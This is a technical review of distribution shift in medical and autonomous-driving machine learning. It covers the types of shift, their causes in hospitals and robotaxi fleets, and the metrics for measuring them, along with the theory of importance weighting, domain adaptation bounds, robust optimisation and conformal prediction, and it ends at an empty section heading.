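# Distribution shift in medicine and autonomous driving: causes, measurement and safety requirements

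## What distribution shift is and what a safety requirement adds

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a program trained to find tumours in one hospital's scans may be used at a hospital with different scanners, or a car whose software was trained on drives in Arizona may have to drive in snow. Medical journals usually call this dataset shift. It tends to make predictions worse, and ordinary testing often misses it because the test data mostly come from the same source as the training data. In medicine and automated driving, a wrong prediction can injure or kill someone, so a hospital or regulator has to judge a model partly by how it will perform on data that nobody has collected yet.

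### What a test score promises

Supervised learning, the method behind most medical and driving models, looks for a function f that takes an input x and returns a guess at the correct answer y. The input might be a chest X-ray and the answer whether the patient has pneumonia. For a car, the input might be the last five seconds of traffic and the answer where each nearby vehicle will be five seconds from now. What a developer would like to minimise, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, is the *risk*: the expected error over every future patient. Nobody can compute that without having seen them all. Training therefore minimises the average error over the n examples at hand, the *empirical risk*:

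R(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

The loss L measures how far a prediction is from the truth. A flexible model can reach an average loss close to zero on its training examples by fitting their quirks, so developers hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the error there.

Test error is a good estimate of true risk only if the training, test and deployment data are independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). As in an opinion poll, the average over a random sample approaches the average of the population it was drawn from, but it does not estimate the average of a different population. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), whose *Shifts* benchmark collects driving, weather and translation data, observe that the i.i.d. assumption is common throughout machine learning but seldom holds in real applications.

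A larger sample from the same source does not solve distribution shift. With ten times as many scans from one clinic, a developer can estimate the error at that clinic more precisely, but the error at the next clinic remains as uncertain as before. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets also hides the problem, because the two sets match by construction. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 contest with a million-dollar prize, in which competitors predicted from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could do very well on held-out scans from that group but mistake signs of another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital.

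### Three types of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of three quantities changes: how often each input occurs, p(x); how often each answer is correct, p(y); or the probability of an answer given the input, p(y|x).

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a prostate cancer model trained mostly on data from younger men and used in a hospital whose patients are older. The older men's prostates differ in size and appearance, but a given image still implies the same diagnosis. In driving, *NuPlan* (2021), a dataset for testing driving software, includes Las Vegas intersections with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction. Training data from a city of narrow streets would contain few scenes like that, even if the right manoeuvre in such a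 scene is the same everywhere. A flexible model that has learned the true relation can still work under covariate shift if its training data included at least a few examples similar to the new inputs, but without them it has to extrapolate.

*Prevalence shift* (also called label shift) is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays constant. It can occur when a screening model moves from a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, to the general population, where few do. In driving, a car must decide whether a stationary vehicle ahead is waiting in traffic or double-parked. *NuPlan* notes that Boston drivers "love to double park", so a stationary vehicle is more likely to be double-parked there than in a city where the habit is rarer.

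*Concept shift* changes p(y|x) itself. In a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) mention the competing definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two hospitals can therefore label identical records differently. Driving rules and customs also vary by place. Pittsburgh has its own custom about who goes first in a left turn, and Singapore drives on the left, so a manoeuvre that is correct in Boston can be dangerous in Singapore with the same cars in the same positions.

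When a disease becomes rarer, p(y|x) changes along with p(y), because the same shadow on a lung is now less likely to be cancer. Prevalence shift is still kept separate from concept shift because this change in p(y|x) follows entirely from p(y), so anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate it. No such calculation exists under concept shift, and Castro and colleagues see little to be done except slowly relabelling data under the new definitions.

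Real shifts rarely fit the three types neatly. A new scanner, for example, can alter how a tumour looks, which changes p(x|y) and matches none of them. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) conjectures that the types occur together more often than not, since a single change in which patients a study admits can produce all of them. The types also call for different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that an alarm reporting only a change in the data doesn't give a hospital the information it needs to choose a fix.

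### Why medical data change

Equipment is the most familiar cause of distribution shift. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis that differ in resolution, noise and contrast depending on the scanner's maker, magnetic field and imaging software. The staff who operate the scanners and mark the lesions also introduce variation. A model can learn to rely on such details. The letter by Finlayson and colleagues cites a hip-fracture detection program that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray.

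Records also change, sometimes without anyone in the clinic noticing. A routine update to the record software can redefine a variable that a model uses as input. Moving to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes changes what a code means. Payment also affects records, and documented diagnoses of sepsis rose when insurers paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. The patient mix shifts when an urban hospital buys rural practices. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a consensus statement on documenting health data, notes that such changes can be slow, like rising life expectancy, or abrupt, like the fall in deaths after a vaccination campaign.

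Treatment causes a subtler problem because it changes the outcome that the model predicts. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so a model fitted to patients from before the drugs were widely used predicts heart attacks that they now prevent. Using a prediction model can also change outcomes. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) warns that introducing an algorithm may change clinical practice and therefore the data. If doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well, and a model retrained on that record may rate similar patients as low-risk.

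The case doctors cite most often shows how hard it is to identify a cause afterwards. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, blame distribution shift, because Covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) is more cautious. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, but more than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave went on to need intensive care or died. Some of the alerts may therefore have been accurate but too numerous for staff to handle, and the number of alerts alone isn't enough to tell whether the problem was this or distribution shift.

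### Why driving data change

Developers of automated cars concentrate their fleets in a few places because each new location is expensive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the largest example in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with public service in September 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles a month later. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that places more than 2,600 vehicles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. If those estimates are about right, about two thirds of the fleet gathers its driving experience in three metropolitan areas with mild or dry climates.

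*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a change of city can matter. A driving model trained on recordings from Boston and run unaltered in simulated Singapore traffic reached its goal in 42% of scenes. This result from a research model is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but any operator expanding abroad also has to handle differences in road layout, traffic rules and how drivers interact.

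Weather and roadworks change the inputs within a single city. In October 2025 Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* described cars that handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, while their ability to drive in snow was still being developed. A year later the company stopped all freeway driving in the United States after its cars had struggled with construction zones and emergency vehicles, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* A construction zone is a difficult shift to handle because the location is familiar and the map may be correct except for the lanes. Other events, such as a mattress in mid-air or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, are so rare that no fleet encounters enough of them to learn from.

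The last cause is the car's own driving. A model trained on recordings of competent human drivers has few examples of the road from positions where those drivers rarely put the car. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next camera image comes from one of those positions, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong and the drift grows. Each decision the car makes affects its next input, whereas an X-ray classifier's output has no effect on the next X-ray it receives.

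### Measuring performance

Many medical and driving models output a score, and the system acts when the score passes a *decision threshold*, for example by recalling a patient or braking. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that score above the threshold. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The *AUC* (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

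AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious faults. If a model's probabilities are accurate, halving them all leaves the AUC unchanged but destroys the model's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients for whom a calibrated model states a 20% risk, about one in five falls ill. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, warns that a model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still mislead clinicians through poor calibration.

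Sensitivity and specificity also fail to capture some effects of a change in prevalence. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients in each of two populations.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 990 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
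| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |

The test's sensitivity, specificity and AUC have not changed. Sensitivity is measured only on ill people and specificity only on healthy people, so neither depends on the ratio between the two groups, and the same is true of AUC. But the share of alarms that are correct has fallen from half to one in twelve. Many studies recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and in such a sample 90% of this test's alarms would be correct.

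When only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule can correct the probabilities. The correction converts the stated probability to odds, then multiplies them by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. Here the odds of disease fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the multiplier is 1/11. A stated probability of 50% has odds of 1:1, which become 1:11, or the 8.3% in the table. The correction requires knowing the new prevalence and being right that nothing else has changed.

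Even a calibrated probability does not show why a prediction is uncertain. *Data uncertainty* comes from unpredictability in the outcome itself. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a driver who approaches a T-junction without indicating, where no amount of training data will reveal which way the car will turn. *Knowledge uncertainty* comes from a lack of relevant training data, as when a self-driving car is deployed in an unfamiliar city, and more data of the right kind reduces it. A radiology model faces data uncertainty when a lesion is truly ambiguous and knowledge uncertainty when the image comes from a type of scanner absent from its training set. Distribution shift should mainly raise knowledge uncertainty, but ordinary training does not prevent a model from assigning 99% probability to its prediction for an input unlike any it has seen.

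### What changes when errors can injure people

Accuracy counts every error alike, and a safety requirement cannot. Let p be the probability that a danger is present, C_FN the cost of missing it and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

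p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a case of sepsis is nine times as bad as a needless alert, the hospital should act at any risk above 10%. If hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake at 0.1%. (Braking for nothing has a cost too, which the driver behind may bear.)

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* (2022) shows how a shift can affect such a rule. Its sepsis model was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used a threshold of 10%. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, it made one more miss and seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance. A 10% threshold implies that one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, so the extra miss outweighs the seven extra false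 alarms, even though they account for most of the additional errors.

The threshold formula also assumes that p is calibrated, which may not hold after a shift. In the earlier example of a disease that has become ten times rarer, if the uncorrected model gives a patient a risk of 10%, the odds correction lowers it to 1%. A hospital that still acts at a stated 10% is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, without having chosen to.

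Averages are less informative when the worst outcomes are rare. If a fatal kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 independent cases has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Dockès and colleagues point out that a model can also perform well overall but poorly on a minority of patients, and they advise researchers who have data from several hospitals to report results for the worst site alongside the average. Distribution shift makes this more urgent, because a situation that was rare in the training data may be common at the next site.

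A safe system must also detect when it should not act on its own prediction. No model can be robust to every possible shift, and *Shifts 2.0* cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best on all problems. Malinin and colleagues therefore treat good uncertainty estimates as equal in importance to robustness. When uncertainty is high, a car can slow down or ask a remote operator for help, and a diagnostic program can pass the scan to a radiologist, which engineers call deferral. Deferral makes a system less useful, and a system that defers every case is safe but useless. It also works only if the fallback is itself safe, but a radiologist may be busy, and a car stopped on a freeway is a hazard.

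People can make the same decision in advance. In November 2026, Waymo paused its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving weather forecast* (2026). No car had to detect anything, because the company compared a forecast with the conditions in which it was willing to operate, which the industry calls an operational design domain. Since Waymo had listed rain among the things its cars could handle a year earlier, the limit presumably depended on how severe the weather would be, and a one-word category like "rain" was too coarse to describe it.

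Finally, a safety requirement means that the maker has to provide proof before release. The maker of a film recommender can release it and fix problems as they appear, but the maker of a sepsis alarm or a robotaxi has to show beforehand that evidence from the places and times it has tested also applies where and when the system will be used. This argument is usually set out in a structured document called a safety case. One way to gather evidence, which Finlayson and colleagues suggest for hospitals, is to run the model silently at the new site, so that it makes predictions on local patients but clinicians don't see them. This reveals differences in scanners, records and patient mix at little risk. It can't reveal shifts that the system itself will cause, because a silent alarm doesn't change treatment, and driving software that runs while a human drives doesn't put the car in positions that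 its own errors would lead to, such as half a metre too close to the kerb.

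## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the data change

A safety case needs to connect test results from one place to performance in another. Theorems can provide that connection, but only if the shift is of a certain kind. They then either put an upper limit on the error in use or give the developer a way to estimate it from data already in hand. Anyone who relies on such a theorem must also show that its condition holds.

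### Reweighting the data already collected

The most direct result applies to covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays the same. Let ℓ(x) be a model's expected loss on input x. Its risk in use is the sum of p_deploy(x) × ℓ(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x) gives

R_deploy = Σ p_deploy(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

The last sum is an average over the training distribution, so a developer can estimate the risk in use from held-out in-domain data by multiplying each example's loss by its weight w(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting.

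Suppose 90% of the scenes in a driving dataset show clear weather and 10% show rain, but the car will meet the two equally often in use. The model errs on 2% of clear scenes and 10% of rainy ones, so its expected error on in-domain data is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Reweighting the data to match the conditions of use gives clear scenes a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and rainy scenes a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The developer learns that the error rate will more than double without having to test the car in the new mix of weather.

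The estimate is less precise than the size of the dataset suggests, because half of the total weight now rests on the rainy tenth of the scenes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measure the loss with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 900 clear and 100 rainy scenes, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. The 1,000 weighted scenes give about as much information as 360 scenes from the new mix.

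Weights can also vary for reasons unrelated to the task. If the new city has more red cars, scenes with red cars get larger weights and the estimate becomes noisier, even though colour doesn't help predict where a car will go. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes learning a compact summary of each input that keeps what matters for the prediction, then computing weights from the summary. The method depends on how good the summary is. If the summary left out wet road surfaces, the weights would miss part of the difference between clear weather and rain.

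In practice the weights are unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). One of their classifiers gave p = 1 for about 2% of the inputs, which would have made those weights infinite, so they limited p to at most 99%. A safety analyst would want a list of the inputs this limit affected, because the training data represent those inputs worst.

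Suppose, for example, that the new city has 45% clear weather, 45% rain and 10% snow, and that the training data contain no snow. The weight for snow would be 0.10/0, which is undefined, and any number put in its place would multiply an error rate that nobody has measured. Clear weather and rain contribute 5.4 percentage points of error. Snow could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 5.4% and 15.4%, and no amount of clear or rainy data can narrow that range. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) simulates the same situation. At a test point outside the range of the training data, an estimator that used up to 10,000 training samples did no better than one that ignored them.

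Having very few snowy scenes in the training data is not much better than having none. If snow appears in 0.1% of training scenes but 10% of scenes in use, each snowy training scene has a weight of 100. A sample of 1,000 training scenes then has a 37% chance of containing no snow, and if it contains one snowy scene, that scene accounts for about a tenth of the estimate. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) generalizes this into a condition, proving a guarantee that holds when no event that is common in use was extremely rare in training. It acknowledges that most cases of practical interest fall outside this guarantee, because they may involve inputs that never occurred in training.

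### The domain adaptation bound

Importance weighting fails if the correct answers change too. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows for such changes. It covers yes-or-no classification and holds for every classifier h in the class H from which the developer chooses, such as all networks of a given design:

error_deploy(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½ d + λ

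The first term is the classifier's error on the training distribution, which a developer can estimate from labelled in-domain data.

The divergence d measures only the differences between training and deployment inputs that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the deployment inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled data, again by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.

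The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on training and deployment data that any single classifier in H could achieve. It is large when no classifier in H does well on both, for example because two hospitals define sepsis differently. Calculating λ requires labelled data from the deployment site.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this lowest combined error. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in use exceeds their disagreement on the training distribution by at most ½d. On the training distribution, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If the training error is 3% and ½d is 10%, the error in use is at most 14% when λ is 1% and at most 43% when λ is 30%, although the unlabelled data could be identical in both cases.

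For modern networks, the bound is more useful for explaining errors than for guaranteeing a limit on them. Estimating d from finite samples adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns its classifiers can fit. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million unlabelled images from each place and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.68, so the bound allows a higher error rate than tossing a coin. Networks with millions of parameters generally have far larger VC dimensions. *ODD* (2025) tests more practical bounds that also use unlabelled data. These mostly failed no more often than their stated probability allowed, though one version exceeded it in a few settings.

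The second term of the bound vanishes if the model is trained so that its internal features have the same distribution at both hospitals, but this can increase the error at the second hospital when prevalence differs. If the features are distributed identically, any classifier that uses them flags the same share q of patients at both hospitals. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease at the first hospital and 1% at the second. The error is at least |10% − q| at the first and |q − 1%| at the second, so the two errors add up to at least 9%. A classifier that is nearly perfect at the first hospital must therefore be wrong about at least roughly 9% of patients at the second, whereas one that flagged no one would be wrong about only 1%.

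### Why no method is robust to every shift

A new scanner might produce a bright spot that never appeared in the training data. The spot might always be a tumour, or it might always be an artefact of the machine. The labelled training scans and the unlabelled scans from the new machine would be the same in both cases, however many were collected. Any program would therefore give the same answers in both cases, and each answer about a spot would be right in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rates on scans with the spot would add up to 100% across the two cases, so in at least one of them it would be wrong half the time or more.

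In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turned this argument into theorems about which of three assumptions are enough for learning: covariate shift, a small divergence d and a small λ. Learning is possible when d and λ are both small. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough, because for every learning method there is then a task on which its error is at least 50% at least half the time.

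The covariate shift assumption, that the same input always has the same answer, helps little on its own. One construction places the training inputs at odd-numbered points on a line, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs at the even-numbered points between them, all labelled 1. The assumption holds because no input occurs in both sets. Likewise, no two medical scans are identical down to the pixel. The assumption is useful only when combined with a second one, that similar inputs have similar answers, which a developer has to justify for the scanner or city in question.

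Measuring a model's accuracy after a shift is difficult for the same reason as training it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine p(y|x) at the new site. For example, the test from the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flags 18% of patients at a hospital where 10% are ill. At a new hospital it flags 10.8%, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill.

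| Assumed shift | What stays the same | Error at the new hospital | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk of illness given the test result | 6.5% | 50% |
| Prevalence shift | Sensitivity and specificity | 10% | 8.3% |

Both rows fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Choosing between them requires labels from the new hospital or medical knowledge of why fewer patients test positive.

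The impossibility results apply to methods that must answer every case and receive no labels from the new site. Relaxing either requirement helps. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) studies algorithms that may reject the deployment data as a whole and must certify a low error only when they accept. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a learner trained only in calm conditions has a minimum excess error that no amount of calm data removes, but that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n effective samples from the new conditions arrive. Variety in the training data can also substitute for labels from a particular new site. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of domains, such as hospitals or cities, that a learner must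 sample to do well across a family of them. The result does not cover a hospital outside that family.

### Preparing for the worst case

If a model can't be robust to every shift, its developer can still choose a set of shifts and prepare for the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation. The developer picks a set U of distributions, the uncertainty set, and solves

minimise over f: the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[L(y, f(x))],

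where E_Q is the expected value when the data follow Q. As *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) puts it, the method judges a decision under the "least favorable" distribution in the set. If the real deployment distribution belongs to U, the maximum is a ceiling on the true risk.

The choice of U can determine which model has the lower worst-case error. The driving model from before has an error rate of 2% in clear weather and 10% in rain, while a more cautious rival has 4% in both. If U allows up to 20% rain, the first model's worst case is 3.6%, which is better than the rival's 4%. If U allows up to 50% rain, the first model's worst case rises to 6%, and the rival is better. But if the weather stays as it was in training, choosing the rival means errors in 4% of scenes instead of 2.8%. Whether the limit should be 20% or 50% depends on where the car will be sold,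 which can't be determined from the training data.

Weather shares are easy to vary, but most shifts have no such simple description, so researchers usually define U as every distribution within some distance of the training data. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets out the common choices of distance. Divergences such as Kullback–Leibler compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs. By that measure, a distribution with any snow is infinitely far from training data without snow, so no finite radius includes it. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses the Wasserstein distance because the distributions it compares have different supports, the sets of inputs that can occur. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it permits new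 inputs if they are close to old ones. However, the result depends on how closeness between inputs is defined. If it is measured pixel by pixel, a street in snow is probably so far from the same street in summer that a set wide enough to include it would also include a great many images no camera will ever record.

Choosing the radius is similarly difficult. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the set's size as critical and notes that statistical formulas can give a radius with a guarantee, though it may be too conservative. These formulas account for sampling error but not for how far the next hospital's population is from the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover that hospital if U is too small, but an overly large U produces a model that brakes far too often or recalls nearly every patient.

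### Conformal prediction

The results so far bound a model's error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, leaves the error alone and adds a range to each prediction, wide enough to contain the truth with a stated probability. It works with any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, set out as follows:

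1. Train the model f on part of the data and set aside n other labelled cases for calibration.
2. Compute the model's error |y − f(x)| on each calibration case.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and 1 − α is the desired coverage.
4. For a new case, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. For a diagnosis, the score in step 2 can be one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, and the output is a set of plausible diagnoses.

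The guarantee is that

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes no ties. The reason is simple. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than q. The argument needs only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. It doesn't require a good model, because a bad one simply produces wide intervals.

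The 90% is an average over future patients and over the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. A hospital installs only one rule, based on one sample, and Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this rule falls short of its target for about half of the possible samples. With 99 calibration cases, the rule's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. A hospital can be more confident of reaching the target if it uses more data and slightly wider intervals. By the standard formula, 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal level of 93.9% give 95% confidence that the installed rule covers at least 90% of patients from the same population.

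### Conformal prediction after a shift

Suppose the car's model predicts where other vehicles will be, and its errors in rain are all larger than its errors in clear weather. In the training mix of 90% clear and 10% rain, a 90% cut-off falls at the largest clear-weather error, so the intervals cover every clear scene and no rainy one. In a 50/50 mix, coverage drops from 90% to 50%.

Weighted conformal prediction restores average coverage of at least 1 − α under covariate shift when the weights are known. Tibshirani and colleagues weight the ranking of calibration errors so that case i counts in proportion to w(xᵢ) = p_deploy(xᵢ)/p_train(xᵢ). The new case also receives a weight and is treated as having an infinitely large error, so an input with an enormous weight gets an infinitely wide interval. With 90 clear and 9 rainy calibration scenes, the ordinary cut-off is the tenth largest error,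 but the weighted one is the second largest. The car's margin then depends on one or two rainy scenes. In an experiment on aircraft wing noise with an artificial shift, weighting raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. The guarantee applies only if every deployment input was possible in training, so it does not cover snow if snow could not have appeared there.

What if nobody knows the weights, or covariate shift doesn't hold? Barber and colleagues bound the damage. Their method gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developer fixes in advance according to how relevant the case seems, for instance by trusting last month's patients more than last year's. For independent cases,

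loss of coverage ≤ 2 × Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of case i and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates a simpler bound for when all the calibration data come from one source, in which coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. In the weather example, the distance is 40 points, the difference between 10% and 50% rain, and coverage fell by exactly 40 points.

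This bound needs no assumption about the type of shift, but it does need the distance, which the same work calls impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions. Two refinements help a little. Barber and colleagues show that only changes in the model's errors matter, so a shift in a feature that the model rightly does not use does not reduce coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. Even with these refinements, a developer has to argue that the distance is small before the hospital has produced labels to check it.

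Online methods wait for the labels and react. After a run of misses they widen the intervals, and after a run of successes they narrow them. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this works under arbitrary shifts, but that the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. A car could miss throughout a week of snow and make up for it with needlessly wide intervals in spring. (Sequential tests, which raise an alarm once harm becomes statistically clear, address a different need and belong with the monitoring of live systems.)

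### When good average coverage hides a failing group

The car that covered every clear scene and no rainy one met its 90% target in the training mix, without any shift. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar medical example, in which intervals with 95% coverage over all patients might have 0% coverage for those under 25. Ideally, a safety requirement would demand 95% coverage for each individual patient. Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, any method that achieves this for continuous inputs such as age or blood pressure must give intervals of infinite expected length.

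Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. These miss only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The difficulty is that the requirement applies to every group of that size, including groups no doctor would think of, such as an arbitrary list of patients.

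Several recent theorems make progress by weakening the guarantee. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives guarantees for groups that the developer names beforehand. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as both elderly and diabetic. The leading term of the error bound is proportional to √(number of groups/n) divided by the group's share of the population, so a group ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many calibration cases for the same precision. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) does not, in its basic form, require named groups. It penalises concentrated failure, for example by limiting the root mean square of the miss rate across inputs. For the car that misses all rain and nothing else, the average miss rate is 10% but the root mean square is √0.1, or about 32%. That car would fail a 10% limit on the root mean square, while a car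 with the same average but misses spread evenly over all weather would pass.

Other results concern what happens after a shift. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the deployment population, so its members have a weight of about 21. Older guarantees for the installed rule effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. Pournaderi proves that, for 95% coverage, the main divisor is instead the average weight among the 5% of the deployment population with the largest weights, which is 5.2. Ten thousand calibration cases then count as about 1,900 instead of 480, which helps a hospital with few labelled cases. But the rule may miss 5% of patients and the subgroup contains only 1%, so the guarantee would still hold if the rule missed every member of the subgroup.

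If the type of shift is unknown, labels from the new site are needed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses some of them to train a second model that predicts where the original model will fail, then calibrates separately for cases where the original model seems reliable and cases where it doesn't. This protects groups that nobody specified in advance, provided the second model can identify them.

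Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out how many labels a stricter requirement takes, namely that coverage hold separately for each correct answer, such as ill and healthy. In one of their image tests, average coverage was 98% while the worst class had 19%. They prove that labelled training data plus unlimited unlabelled data from the new site can't in general fix this without making the sets needlessly large. Their alternative is an audit with labelled cases from each class. With m cases in a class and K classes, a useful cut-off at confidence 1 − δ first becomes possible when

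m ≥ ln(δ/2K) / ln(1 − α).

For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the minimum is 42 cases per class. If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 42 of them takes about 4,200 labelled patients on average. Raising the required coverage to 99% raises the minimum to 437 cases per class, or about 43,700 patients. Similar arithmetic for rare events explains why it takes so many miles to demonstrate a car's safety.

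## Benchmarks built from other hospitals, cities and seasons

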